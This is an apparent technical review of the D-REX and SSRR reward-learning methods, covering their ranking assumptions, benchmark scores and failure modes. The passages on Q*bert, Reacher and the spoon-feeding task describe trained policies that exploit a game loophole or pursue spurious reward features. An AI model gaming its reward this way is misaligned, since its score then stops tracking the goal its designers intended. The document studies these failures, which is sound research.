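How much harm a mistake does depends largely on whether the policy can recover from it. A second theorem by Ross and colleagues accounts for this. Let u be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and measure q in the states that the policy itself visits. The extra cost is then at most uTq. With T = 1,000, q = 0.1 and u = 3, that is 300, against 100,000 from the squared bound. If a single mistake can ruin the whole run, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T. This is also only an upper limit, but it shows that the D-REX argument needs information about how recoverable mistakes are in the task. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that a learner that cannot copy the expert everywhere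 has to interact with the environment to find out which mistakes are especially harmful. D-REX runs its noisy policies in the environment, but it labels them without using the consequences of their mistakes.

The appendix therefore shows only that noisier runs contain more suboptimal actions on average, and that in long runs the actual counts stay close to those averages. This result assumes that β is constant, that steps are independent, and that the clone does better than random guessing. It does not establish an ordering of returns.

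D-REX's other assumption, that the clone earns more than a random policy, implies that ε = 0 does better than ε = 1, but it doesn't determine the order of the levels between them. In a task with a single step it would, because the expected return is a weighted average of the clone's and the random policy's, and so falls steadily as ε rises. With two steps, the expected return can rise before it falls. Suppose two cloned actions earn 5, two random actions earn 3, and one of each, in either order, earns 8. At ε = 0.5 the four combinations are equally likely, and the expected return is (5 + 8 + 8 + 3)/4 = 6, which is higher than at either end. Whether real tasks behave like this has to be measured, and Brown and colleagues found that the decline was nearly monotonic on average in their own tasks.

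### One run against another

Even if the average return fell steadily as noise increased, some labels would be wrong, because D-REX compares individual runs. Chen and colleagues therefore state its assumption more strictly, as requiring every run with more noise to have a lower return than every run with less. Returns vary too much for this to hold. On Hopper, the cloned policy had an average return of 944 and a standard deviation of 208.

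Suppose that two noise levels have average returns of 900 and 800, and that the returns at each level are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 200. The difference between two independent runs, one from each level, has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or about 283. When the difference is negative, the noisier run has the higher return and the pair is ranked wrongly. This happens 36% of the time, which is almost as high as the error rate of the crowd workers' labels for Enduro. If the averages are 900 and 300 instead, it happens only about 2% of the time.

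This is why Brown and colleagues discard pairs with similar noise levels in the robot experiments. To see how much the rule could help, assume that the average return falls in a straight line by 1,000 points between no noise and full noise, with the same standard deviation throughout:

| Gap between noise levels | Difference in average return | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 43% |
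| 0.1 | 100 | 36% |
| 0.3 | 300 | 14% |
| 0.6 | 600 | 2% |

Over the full robot schedule of 20 levels, about 17% of labels would be wrong. Removing every pair with a gap below 0.3 lowers this to about 6%, because the discarded labels are wrong 31% of the time. T-REX tolerated about 15% wrong labels in the Hopper tests by Brown and colleagues, so in this example the rule moves the share from just above that level to well below it. The share would be higher for a task with a shallower decline or more variable runs, and cutting the runs into snippets adds more errors.

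Making more runs at each noise level does not reduce the share of wrong labels, although it gives the reward network a better chance of picking up the overall trend. A more direct remedy is to remove some of the luck from each comparison. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) describes a version of D-REX that runs the noisy clone inside a learned model of the environment and compares only runs that begin in the same state. If differences in the starting state account for half of the variance in returns, this lowers the error rate from 36% to 31% when the average returns are 900 and 800, and from 14% to 7% when the averages differ by 300 points.

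The same version also ranks every original demonstration above every run of the clone, including runs without noise. This assumes that the demonstrator is better than the clone, which was not always true in the original D-REX experiments.

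## Did D-REX beat its demonstrators, and what did its rewards measure?

D-REX outscored the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks on which Brown and colleagues tested it in 2019. The demonstrators were half-trained PPO agents rather than people, so the results don't show how D-REX handles human habits and lapses. These agents also left plenty of room for improvement, since PPO scores much higher on these tasks when it has the true reward. D-REX trains its final policy with PPO too, so its training algorithm was capable of those higher scores.

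The final training took 1 million steps on each robot task and 50 million frames on each game. Brown and colleagues trained three times per task with different random seeds and reported only the best result, averaged over 20 trials. They picked it by true return, which a real user could not measure. Picking the best also raises the scores. If results across seeds are normally distributed, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. With a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200, the reported score would be about 1,170 on average.

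### How the clones and the learned rewards behaved

Before learning any rewards, Brown and colleagues checked the ranking assumption by plotting each clone's true return against the noise level. With little noise, most clones performed about as well as their demonstrators. As the noise increased, the average return fell until it matched the random policy's.

On Hopper, the clone's standard deviation is 208, so an average over five runs at each noise level has a standard error of about 93. Even a fall from the clone's average of 944 to zero would be a drop of only 50 points per noise level. The plots can therefore show the overall decline but not the order of neighboring levels.

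Clones usually matched their demonstrators, but on HalfCheetah the demonstration scored 188 and the clone averaged −116. The noisy runs therefore ranged mostly from poor to worse, and the reward network had few examples of even mediocre running.

Brown and colleagues next checked the learned rewards by summing them along each trajectory, rescaling the totals to the range of the true returns, and plotting them against those returns. The plots include the noisy runs, the original demonstrations, and new trajectories from PPO agents that had trained for longer than the demonstrator. The new trajectories are the most important test because many of them are better than anything the reward network had seen. The researchers describe the correlation as "relatively strong" on most tasks but give no coefficients.

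However, the stronger agents had trained on the true reward, so they improved at the intended task. Training on the learned reward pushes a policy toward any states where that reward is high, including ones no good player would visit. The plots provide little information about those states, so the final policies' scores are better evidence.

### The scores

Brown and colleagues compared D-REX with the cloned policy and with GAIL (Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning). GAIL trains a classifier to tell the learner's behavior from the demonstrator's, and rewards the learner for behavior that the classifier mistakes for the demonstrator's. All figures below are true returns, and all except the best demonstration and the worst run are averages:

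| Task | Demonstrator | Best demonstration | D-REX | D-REX, worst run | Clone | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 2,072 | – | 944 | 2,700 |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | 973 | – | −116 | 85 |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 2,916 | 1,269 | 1,778 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 | 62 | 29.8 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 247.9 | 152 | 83.4 | 62.4 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 | −21 | 8.6 | −3.4 |
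| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,544 | 7,675 | 1,014 | 738 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 | 800 | 530 | 554 |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 1,123 | 575 | 427 | 365 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration by 77% on Hopper and 418% on HalfCheetah. The Hopper result is less solid than it looks, partly because GAIL, which is designed only to imitate, scored higher. The D-REX policy's returns on Hopper also averaged 2,072 with a standard deviation of 1,574, so some of the 20 runs were probably worse than the demonstrations. On HalfCheetah, the standard deviation was only 96.

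The worst runs matter if a single failure would be serious. On five of the seven games, even the worst D-REX run beat the best demonstration. On Space Invaders, the worst run beat the worst demonstration, which scored 190, but not the best. On Pong, it lost the game by the largest possible margin. Brown and colleagues do not give worst cases for the robots. These would have been most informative for Hopper, because its returns were erratic.

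Pong is the one clear failure. The demonstrator won by 3.7 points on average and the clone by 8.6, but the D-REX policy lost by 9.5. A reward that is positive at every step may be part of the reason, because a player can collect more of it by dragging out a close game than by winning 21–0 quickly.

Brown and colleagues report an average gain of 39% over the best demonstration on the Atari games, excluding Q*bert. The scores in the table reproduce this figure only if Pong, where the score fell from 14 to −9.5, counts as a loss of 168%. The gains on the other five games are 226% on Beam Rider, 85% on Enduro, 61% on Breakout, 21% on Space Invaders and 11% on Seaquest. The percentage for Pong means little, since its scores run from −21 to 21 and zero is a draw. Excluding Pong as well would raise the average to 81%, and including all seven games would raise it to 398%. The median over all seven,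 61%, depends less on these choices.

### The Q*bert loophole

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their color, and advances to the next level when all of them have changed. The D-REX policy scored more than 26 times as much as the best demonstration. Brown and colleagues say it exploited a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points, but they don't describe the loophole. The best-known one, which researchers at the University of Freiburg reported in 2018, appears after the first level. If the player keeps hopping around seemingly at random, the game sometimes fails to advance, the cubes blink, and the score keeps rising.

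In Q*bert, the true return is a poor measure of good play because it is the game's score, which counts exploiting a bug as success. The demonstrations scored far too little to have relied on the bug, so excluding Q*bert from the average was reasonable. The result still shows that reinforcement learning on a D-REX reward can find behavior very different from the demonstrations. That behavior happened to raise the score here, but the learned reward does not guarantee that it will.

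### Did the rewards measure skill or survival?

Because D-REX's labels record only noise, the reward network could fit them by recognizing jerky movement or by favoring whatever keeps a run going. Either could raise the score without capturing the goal of the task. The scores of the agent that received a constant reward of 1 per step indicate how much survival alone can achieve on the games. The last column below gives this agent's gain over the demonstrator's average as a share of D-REX's gain:

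| Game | Reward of 1 per step | D-REX | Share of D-REX's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,584 | 7,220 | 71% |
| Breakout | 68.9 | 94.7 | 57% |
| Enduro | 0 | 247.9 | none |
| Pong | −5.3 | −9.5 | both lost ground |
| Q*bert | 17,074 | 22,544 | 75% |
| Seaquest | 1 | 801 | none |
| Space Invaders | 624 | 1,123 | 15% |

The results on Enduro and Seaquest are the best evidence for D-REX. In both games the constant reward taught the agent only to idle, so D-REX must have learned something other than a reward for staying alive. The do-nothing trajectories at the bottom of its ranking may have helped, but they only discourage idling and contain no examples of overtaking cars or shooting sharks. Survival also explains little of the gain on Space Invaders.

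On Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, rewarding survival alone produced more than half of the improvement. This does not prove that the D-REX reward was mostly a survival bonus, because two different rewards can lead to similar scores. But these three games, which include D-REX's largest Atari gains, are weak evidence that it inferred what the demonstrator was trying to do. The Q*bert agent scored 20 times as high as the best demonstration, so it probably found the loophole too.

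Brown and colleagues also looked at which parts of the screen affected the learned reward. They covered a three-by-three-pixel patch, measured how much the predicted reward changed, and repeated this across the whole frame to make a heat map. They also picked out the screens with the highest and lowest predicted rewards from 15 games not used for training.

On Seaquest, the reward was lowest in the frame just before a shark hit the submarine and highest in a frame with no threat nearby. The heat map was brightest around the submarine and nearby enemies. A constant reward cannot distinguish these two frames, and a detector of jerky movement can do so only if jerkiness happens to coincide with danger. The network had apparently learned to assign low reward when a collision was imminent, which helps an agent avoid one.

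The other games are harder to interpret. On Breakout, the reward was highest for a screen with many bricks gone and lowest for an intact wall. On Space Invaders, it was highest for a screen with most of the aliens destroyed and lowest for the very start of the game. These rewards make sense, but they also fit a network whose output depends mainly on how late it is in the game. D-REX encourages this by requiring that the better snippet start no earlier than the worse one. On Enduro, the reward was highest when the lighting changed as the car entered a new section of the track. Lighting has no value in itself, but it shows how far the race has progressed.

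The Pong network responded to the ball and paddles but also to specks outside the playing field. On Q*bert, the researchers could not clearly interpret the heat map. A heat map shows only where a change in the picture alters the reward, so a network can respond to the right object and still have learned the wrong goal.

### When a fall ends the run

The constant-reward test covered only the games. Chen and colleagues, who developed SSRR, later pointed out that on robot tasks too, a reward can match the true return just by tracking survival. In the usual version of Hopper, the run ends when the robot falls over. The return is almost proportional to how long the robot stays up, so the total from any positive constant reward correlates almost perfectly with it. The same is true of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot.

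Suppose three Hopper runs last 100, 300 and 900 steps and earn an average of 2.0, 2.4 and 2.2 points per step, for true returns of 200, 720 and 1,980. A reward of 1 per step ignores how the robot moves, but its returns of 100, 300 and 900 have a correlation of 0.999 with the true returns. Training on it would also work fairly well because, according to Chen and colleagues, Hopper cannot stand still or hop backward, so it has to hop forward to stay up.

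They therefore turned off early termination on Hopper and Ant for every method, during both training and evaluation. Every run then lasts equally long, so a constant reward gives every run the same return.

Brown and colleagues' 2019 paper does not mention switching off the early ending of runs. If it was on, the good fit in Hopper's extrapolation plot may partly reflect how long the runs lasted. Chen and colleagues note that D-REX compares snippets of equal length, so adding the same constant to every step's reward leaves the pairwise loss unchanged. The network could therefore learn a survival bonus even though the ranking doesn't train it to. Because the plot uses the sum of rewards over each run, any such bonus would add more to longer runs. It matters less during reinforcement learning, because D-REX subtracts a running mean from the rewards in the robot tasks.

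Hopper's score of 2,072 is a true return and higher than the demonstrator's, so it stands despite the objection. But it is less informative about the learned reward, because an agent with a constant reward might have done as well, and Brown and colleagues did not test one on Hopper. Survival could also help explain why GAIL did so well there, since the standard GAIL reward is positive at every step. HalfCheetah runs do not end early, so the objection doesn't apply to them. The fivefold improvement on HalfCheetah is the best evidence from the robots that D-REX learned more than survival.

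Chen and colleagues also reran D-REX without the shortcut of early ending, and its learned policies still beat the best demonstrations. They averaged 1,574 against 1,253 on Hopper (26% higher), 1,619 against 1,085 on HalfCheetah (49%) and 2,185 against 1,202 on Ant (82%). The demonstrators were again partly trained agents, this time from a different reinforcement learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic.

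For these results, Chen and colleagues also learned five rewards per task and trained a policy on the one that correlated best with the true return. They found that the results depended heavily on which noisy runs the reward network was given. On Hopper, rewards learned from the clone's noisy runs had an average correlation of about zero with the true return, so a user choosing one without knowing the true return could easily have picked a useless one. The 2019 experiments don't show this risk because Brown and colleagues changed the seed only for the reinforcement learning step.

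### Accurate rankings, wrong rewards

A reward that ranks new runs correctly can still lead to bad behavior. Tien, He and colleagues studied this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using runs generated much as in D-REX. They replaced an expert policy's actions with random ones at six noise levels from 0 to 1, then trained a reward network on pairs of these runs. Unlike D-REX, they labeled each pair by the runs' true returns, so wrong labels cannot explain the failures they found.

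One of their tasks was Reacher, in which a simulated two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. They made 324 runs, which form 52,326 pairs. The learned reward ranked 96.6% of held-out pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it folded the arm and spun it very fast. That policy reached the target in 10% of runs and had an average true return of −42.7, while a policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 83% and had a return of −5.6. The learned reward gave the spinning policy a return of 45.0 and the successful one only 3.4, so the fault was in the learned reward rather than in reinforcement learning.

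The true reward on Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the force used, but the network also received other measurements, including joint speed. In the training runs, joint speed had a weak positive correlation with reward, so the network learned to reward speed slightly.

Even such a small error can dominate the reward. In an invented example, if the bonus were 0.01 per unit of speed and the arm moved at speeds of up to 5, the bonus would add at most 0.05 per step and hardly affect the ranking. But a policy that spun the arm at a speed of 500 would earn 5 per step, which could easily outweigh the penalty for missing the target. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant measurements, performance improved drastically.

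In another task, a robot arm had to feed a person with a spoon. Most of the noisy runs approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon toward the back of the head almost always brought it closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. This time, the misleading measurement was relevant to the task, so removing irrelevant ones did not help. The learned reward ordered 97.6% of test pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it succeeded in 60% of runs, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward.

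D-REX is at least as exposed to these errors. Its noisy runs also come from a single policy, so they tend to approach the task from one side, and some of its labels are wrong. More labels would not necessarily help. When Tien and colleagues simulated a rater who mislabeled just under 3% of the pairs, adding data seemed to make the learned policy worse. In their Reacher tests, though, generating runs with noise worked as well as or better than taking them from an agent at different stages of training.

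HalfCheetah again did better. With 7,140 pairs or more, a policy trained on the true reward scored about as high under the learned reward as the policy trained on the learned reward, or higher. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task's simplicity, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as a direct input. D-REX's most convincing robot result therefore comes from a task where a network is unlikely to learn the wrong goal.

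The theorem that Brown and colleagues give for beating a demonstrator depends on errors of this kind. It assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most 1. The learner is certain to beat the demonstrator if

J(π*) − J(D) > d + 2e / (1 − γ).

The left side is the gap between the optimal policy and the average demonstration. On the right, e is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and d is the largest difference between the optimal policy and the learner in the discounted total of any one feature. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no return can exceed 100, so neither can the left side. An error of 0.5 in a single state makes the second term 2 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 100, and the condition fails. That state need not appear in any demonstration or noisy run, so accuracy on held-out runs cannot establish that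 the condition holds. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so D-REX can still succeed when the condition fails.

### Later studies of the same confusion

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) reproduced the problem in a simpler setting in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, using small grid worlds where an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops, so in runs that go straight to the goal, still water coincides with reaching the goal. In the version with lava in the way, ordinary preference learning had an average return of 8.7 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.8, mainly because the agent learned the wrong goal with some seeds. Their remedy selects the most informative runs for a person to rank. This raised the average to 17.7 but requires the human labeling that D-REX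 is meant to avoid.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained a reward for picking up the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red. The learned reward ordered 98% of new pairs correctly when the colors stayed the same, but only 54% when the researchers swapped the colors. With camera images as input, the swap reduced accuracy from 83% to 17%, so the network was usually choosing by color.

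Adding a second task in which the larger cube was blue raised accuracy after the swap to only 60% without images. Also giving the network the reason for each preference, "the cube is larger", raised it to 82%. D-REX cannot supply such reasons because it only records which run in a pair had less noise.

Reward models for language models have similar faults. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives the example of response length, which can raise the learned reward without improving the answer, much as a longer game can raise a learned return without better play. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model had to find the odd one out among five foods. When four of the five always came from the same category, such as fruit, the model probably learned to choose whatever was not a fruit, and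 it often did no better than guessing on other categories.

### D-REX in other hands

*DREX in MetaDrive*, from the open-source reinforcement learning project OpenDILab, applies D-REX to simulated driving. The reward network receives an overhead map of the traffic and the car's steering and speed. It trains on 20 runs at each of 11 noise levels from 0 to 1. OpenDILab compares a PPO agent trained on this reward with one trained on an expert-written reward, and plots how often each completes the route. It does not compare either agent with the demonstrator, so the results do not show whether the D-REX agent drives better than the demonstrator.

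Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test in *SPLASH!*, using human demonstrations from 50 games of capture-the-flag between simulated boats. A person controlled one team by choosing maneuvers such as "attack" or "guard", and won 47 games. The cloned policy won 99 out of 100 games against the same scripted opponent. The researchers then ran the cloned policy at noise levels from 0.5 to 1 and used the runs to learn one reward with D-REX and another with their own method, SPLASH.

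The D-REX reward predicted the score, which is a team's captures minus its opponent's, much less accurately than the SPLASH reward did. During a game, the D-REX reward fluctuated without clearly rising when the team captured a flag or falling when the opponent did. SPLASH had an advantage in this comparison because it discards pairs whose noise labels contradict the score or the outcome, while D-REX uses neither.

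Crowley and colleagues also identify a flaw in D-REX unrelated to noisy labels. Suppose a team loses 0–3 in one run and 0–5 in a noisier one. D-REX may pair a snippet from the end of the first run, when the team is three captures behind, with one from the start of the second, when the score is still 0–0, and label the losing position as better. The rule about starting times allows this pair, even though a team can fall behind as a contest goes on.

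The experiment tested only the accuracy of the rewards. Crowley and colleagues did not train a policy on either reward, and the real boats they raced on the Charles River in Boston ran the cloned policy. Whether D-REX could have outplayed the demonstrator remains untested.

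## How does self-supervised reward regression use the noise–performance curve?

D-REX records the exact noise level of every run it generates, but its ranking loss uses only the order. If a run at ε = 0.5 ranks below a run at ε = 0, the label is the same whether the noise lowered the score by ten points or a thousand. Chen and colleagues objected in 2020 that this discards useful information, and designed SSRR to use it. SSRR estimates how far performance falls at each noise level, then trains a reward function to reproduce those estimates.

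### The midpoint result

The objection rests on a short calculation. Take three runs with noise levels ε₁ < ε₂ < ε₃, and let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be their returns under the learned reward. The three runs form three labeled pairs, and the pairwise loss −log P for all of them adds up to

L = log(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)) + log(1 + e^(r₃ − r₂)) + log(1 + e^(r₃ − r₁)).

Now hold r₁ and r₃ fixed and vary r₂. Writing s(x) for 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), the slope of the loss is

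s(r₂ − r₁) − s(r₃ − r₂).

Because s is strictly increasing, the slope is zero only when r₂ − r₁ = r₃ − r₂, or r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2. The slope is negative below that value and positive above it, so the loss is lowest when the middle return is halfway between the other two.

This result does not depend on the noise levels. Suppose the outer returns are 4 and 0. The two terms that contain r₂ add up to 0.25 when the middle return is 2 and to 0.66 when it is 3.9. The best value is 2 whether the noise levels are 0, 50% and 100% or 0, 1% and 100%. But noise of 1% replaces only about ten actions in a 1,000-step run and may barely lower the return, while 50% may ruin the run.

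Much the same happens with more levels. If the highest and lowest returns among four runs are 6 and 0, the loss is lowest when the middle two are about 4.05 and 1.95, which is close to even spacing.

It is less clear how far this carries over to a real reward network. The calculation lets the middle return vary freely, but a network assigns rewards to states, and the return of a run is the sum of those rewards. Suppose a robot travels 10 meters without noise, 9.9 meters at 1% noise and 1 meter at 100%. If the learned reward is w per meter, the returns are 10w, 9.9w and w. The midpoint between the highest and lowest returns is 5.5w, but the middle return is 9.9w whatever the value of w. The network could move it toward the midpoint only by finding another feature that separates the 1% runs from the noise-free ones. The theorem therefore describes a bias in the loss, and the features and shared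 parameters determine how much of that bias reaches the learned reward.

The example with 1% noise also leaves out a rule used in the original robot experiments. Brown and colleagues discarded pairs whose noise levels were less than 0.3 apart, so they would never have compared a clean run with one at 1%, and the calculation depends on that comparison. Their rule took some account of the size of the gap, though only crudely.

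### The measured curves

To find out how performance really falls, Chen and colleagues trained policies on five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks and mixed in random actions. They used three reinforcement learning algorithms and tested each policy 20 times. For the PPO agents, they used five evenly spaced noise levels on the games and 20 on the robot tasks. The cost of a given amount of noise varied with the task and with the policy, and the curves generally had the shape of a sigmoid:

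σ(ε) = c / (1 + exp(−k(ε − x₀))) + y₀.

When c is positive, a falling curve has a negative k. Performance starts near y₀ + c, stays fairly level, drops most steeply at ε = x₀, and flattens out near y₀. A larger |k| makes the drop more sudden.

The researchers measured fit by R², the share of the variation in performance that a curve accounts for. The sigmoid's R² averaged 0.996, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across tasks and policies. The curve implied by D-REX averaged 0.812, with a standard deviation of 0.153. That curve is presumably a straight line, since the midpoint rule gives evenly spaced returns for evenly spaced noise levels.

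Part of this advantage comes from the sigmoid's four adjustable parameters, which make it almost certain to fit well when each game has only five noise levels. The robot tasks are a better test because they have 20 levels each.

These were also fully trained policies, and the researchers scored them with the true reward. SSRR uses a policy learned from poor demonstrations and has no access to the true reward. Such a policy performs closer to random even before noise is added, so its curve has less room to fall and may not have the same shape.

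### A first policy and a rough reward

SSRR needs a policy to disturb and some way to score the disturbed runs. It gets both from AIRL (Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning), a method introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017). Like GAIL, AIRL trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell the demonstrator's actions from the learner's. In AIRL the discriminator has a particular form:

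D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)).

Here D, the discriminator's output, is the estimated probability that an action came from the demonstrator, π(a | s) is the probability of that action under the learner's current policy, and f is a neural network. If the policy picks an action with probability 0.2 and exp f is 0.6, then D = 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, so the action looks more like the demonstrator's than the learner's. If exp f is also 0.2, then D = 0.5, which means the action is estimated to be equally likely to have come from either.

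Each round of training runs the policy, adjusts f to classify the actions better, and then trains the policy on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a | s). As the policy comes to resemble the demonstrator, D approaches 0.5 everywhere. GAIL's discriminator is then useless as a reward because it gives the same output for every action. In AIRL, D = 0.5 requires exp f = π, so f becomes the log of the policy's action probabilities and still distinguishes common actions from rare ones.

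Fu and colleagues derive this for demonstrations from an optimal policy, in which case f is a valid reward. If the demonstrator is clumsy, f is high for whatever they usually do, including habitual mistakes. Even with good demonstrations, Fu and colleagues found cases where this version of the reward "simply encourages mimicking the expert policy". To avoid this, they developed a second version with a separate term that depends only on the state. The equations in the SSRR paper use the simpler first version.

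The rough reward in SSRR mostly measures resemblance to the demonstrator. Its curve shows how quickly runs stop resembling the demonstrations as noise increases, which matches the decline in performance only if resemblance and performance fall together. They often do, because a robot that is falling over performs badly and looks unlike the demonstrator, even a mediocre one.

### From noisy runs to a final reward

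The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Train AIRL on the demonstrations to get a first policy and a rough reward.
2. Run the policy at many noise levels, as in D-REX.
3. Add up the rough reward over each run and fit the sigmoid to the totals by least squares.
4. Train a new reward network whose total over each run matches the curve at that run's noise level.
5. Train a policy on the new reward with reinforcement learning.

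In a follow-up, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, give the number of noise levels as 21, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The loss in step 4 is the average over runs of

(Σ R(sₜ, aₜ) − σ(ε))²,

where R is the new reward and the sum covers all steps of the run. Unlike the reward in D-REX, R depends on the action as well as the state.

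Suppose the fit in step 3 gives c = 900, k = −10, x₀ = 0.4 and y₀ = 100, and that each run lasts 1,000 steps. The network trains on snippets, so the target has to shrink in proportion to their length. A snippet of 100 steps gets a tenth of the value for the whole run:

| Noise level | Target for the whole run | Target for a 100-step snippet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 983.8 | 98.4 |
| 0.01 | 982.1 | 98.2 |
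| 0.2 | 892.7 | 89.3 |
| 0.4 | 550.0 | 55.0 |
| 0.5 | 342.0 | 34.2 |
| 0.8 | 116.2 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 102.2 | 10.2 |

If the network's rewards over a snippet at ε = 0.2 add up to 80, the squared error is (80 − 89.3)², or about 86, and training raises the total. The targets for 1% and 50% noise are 982.1 and 342.0. The midpoint rule would set both targets to 543.0.

Every run at a given noise level gets the same target, regardless of its total under the rough reward. Five runs at ε = 0.4 might have rough totals of 300, 480, 560, 610 and 800, but the target for each is 550. Chen and colleagues compare this to a low-pass filter, which removes rapid fluctuations from a signal. The rough reward comes from a neural network and can jump erratically between similar runs, and fitting a smooth curve removes the jumps. It also removes real differences between runs at the same noise level. If the run that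 scored 800 was much better than the one that scored 300, the targets used to train the new reward network don't reflect that.

Snippets add a further error, much as they do in D-REX. Rescaling assumes that return accumulates at a constant rate during a run, so a snippet in which the robot lies on the ground gets the same target as one from before it fell.

SSRR's regression fixes the size of the learned reward, though only on the scale of the rough reward. D-REX leaves the size open, because doubling every reward lowers its pairwise loss as long as the order is right. In SSRR, doubling every reward moves the totals away from their targets.

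SSRR can outperform the demonstrator, even though no target in the table is higher than 983.8, the value for a run without noise, because the network learns a reward for individual steps. Suppose a robot runs at 2 meters per second without noise and at 1.1 at ε = 0.4. A reward of about 0.5 per step for each meter per second comes close to both targets. A policy that ran at 4 meters per second would then earn about 2,000, twice the highest target. As with D-REX, this works only if the network has learned to reward speed itself rather than something that merely correlated with speed in the noisy runs.

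Step 3 doesn't force the curve to slope downward. If the rough reward rose with noise, the least-squares fit would be a rising sigmoid, and the final reward would favor random behavior. D-REX fixes the direction in advance, while SSRR gets it from the reward AIRL learns.

### Noisy-AIRL

AIRL trains its discriminator on the demonstrations and on runs of the current policy. The rough reward also has to score very noisy runs, which reach states found in neither, such as a robot lying on its back. The values of f are unreliable in those states.

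Chen and colleagues therefore add noise to the policy while AIRL is still training, so that the discriminator sees such states. They call this variant Noisy-AIRL. The added noise creates a problem of its own, because the discriminator should learn to recognize the policy's actions and many of the recorded ones are now random. To correct for this, each recorded step counts in the discriminator's loss with the weight

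π(a | s) / π_ε(a | s),

where π is the policy without noise and π_ε the policy with it. This is an importance weight, a standard device for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another.

Suppose a game has six actions, and the policy picks the most likely one with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.02. At ε = 0.5, the noisy policy picks the most likely action with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5/6 = 0.533 and each of the others with probability 0.093. The most likely action therefore gets a weight of 0.9/0.533 = 1.69, and each of the others gets 0.02/0.093 = 0.21. The average weight is 1, and random actions have little influence even though they make up much of the data.

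The weight corrects only for how the noise changes the choice of action in each state. A full correction would also account for how the noise changes which states the policy reaches, by multiplying the ratios of all earlier steps. That would cancel the benefit of the noise, which is to train the discriminator on a wider range of states.

### How accurate the rewards were

SSRR differs from D-REX in two respects, the loss and the source of the noisy runs. Chen and colleagues separated them by training both losses on runs from behavioral cloning, AIRL and Noisy-AIRL. They made five data sets for each combination and measured the reward correlation over both the training runs and new ones. The table shows the average correlation and its standard deviation:

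| Task | Source of noisy runs | SSRR loss | D-REX loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Noisy-AIRL | 0.941 ± 0.025 | 0.860 ± 0.018 |
| HalfCheetah | AIRL | 0.917 ± 0.017 | 0.895 ± 0.029 |
| HalfCheetah | Behavioral cloning | 0.883 ± 0.052 | 0.845 ± 0.028 |
| Hopper | Noisy-AIRL | 0.940 ± 0.008 | 0.880 ± 0.017 |
| Hopper | AIRL | 0.813 ± 0.031 | 0.797 ± 0.015 |
| Hopper | Behavioral cloning | −0.050 ± 0.031 | −0.023 ± 0.129 |
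| Ant | Noisy-AIRL | 0.970 ± 0.006 | 0.199 ± 0.010 |
| Ant | AIRL | 0.615 ± 0.024 | 0.335 ± 0.045 |
| Ant | Behavioral cloning | 0.649 ± 0.071 | 0.621 ± 0.024 |

SSRR with Noisy-AIRL has the highest correlation on every task, but the new loss is not always the reason. With cloned policies, switching from the D-REX loss to the SSRR loss made little difference on any of the three tasks. On Hopper, almost all of the improvement came from the data. Using Noisy-AIRL runs raised D-REX's correlation from about zero to 0.880, and the SSRR loss added another 0.06.

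The strongest evidence for the regression comes from Ant, where training D-REX on Noisy-AIRL runs lowered its correlation from 0.621 to 0.199, while SSRR reached 0.970 on the same kind of data. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise in a cloned policy may happen to suit the pairwise model better on this task, but they did not test this. The midpoint theorem alone doesn't explain D-REX's drop, since the same pairwise loss worked well on the same type of data for the other two robots.

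The paper's introduction and table give different correlations for D-REX. The introduction lists 0.854 for HalfCheetah, 0.797 for Hopper and 0.621 for Ant. The table lists 0.845, −0.023 and 0.621 for the original method, which uses behavioral cloning. The HalfCheetah discrepancy looks like two swapped digits, and the introduction's Hopper figure is the result for D-REX on AIRL runs. The abstract's "~0.75" for prior work matches the average of the introduction's figures, but the table's figures average 0.48. The headline comparison therefore makes D-REX look better than the original version did in these experiments.

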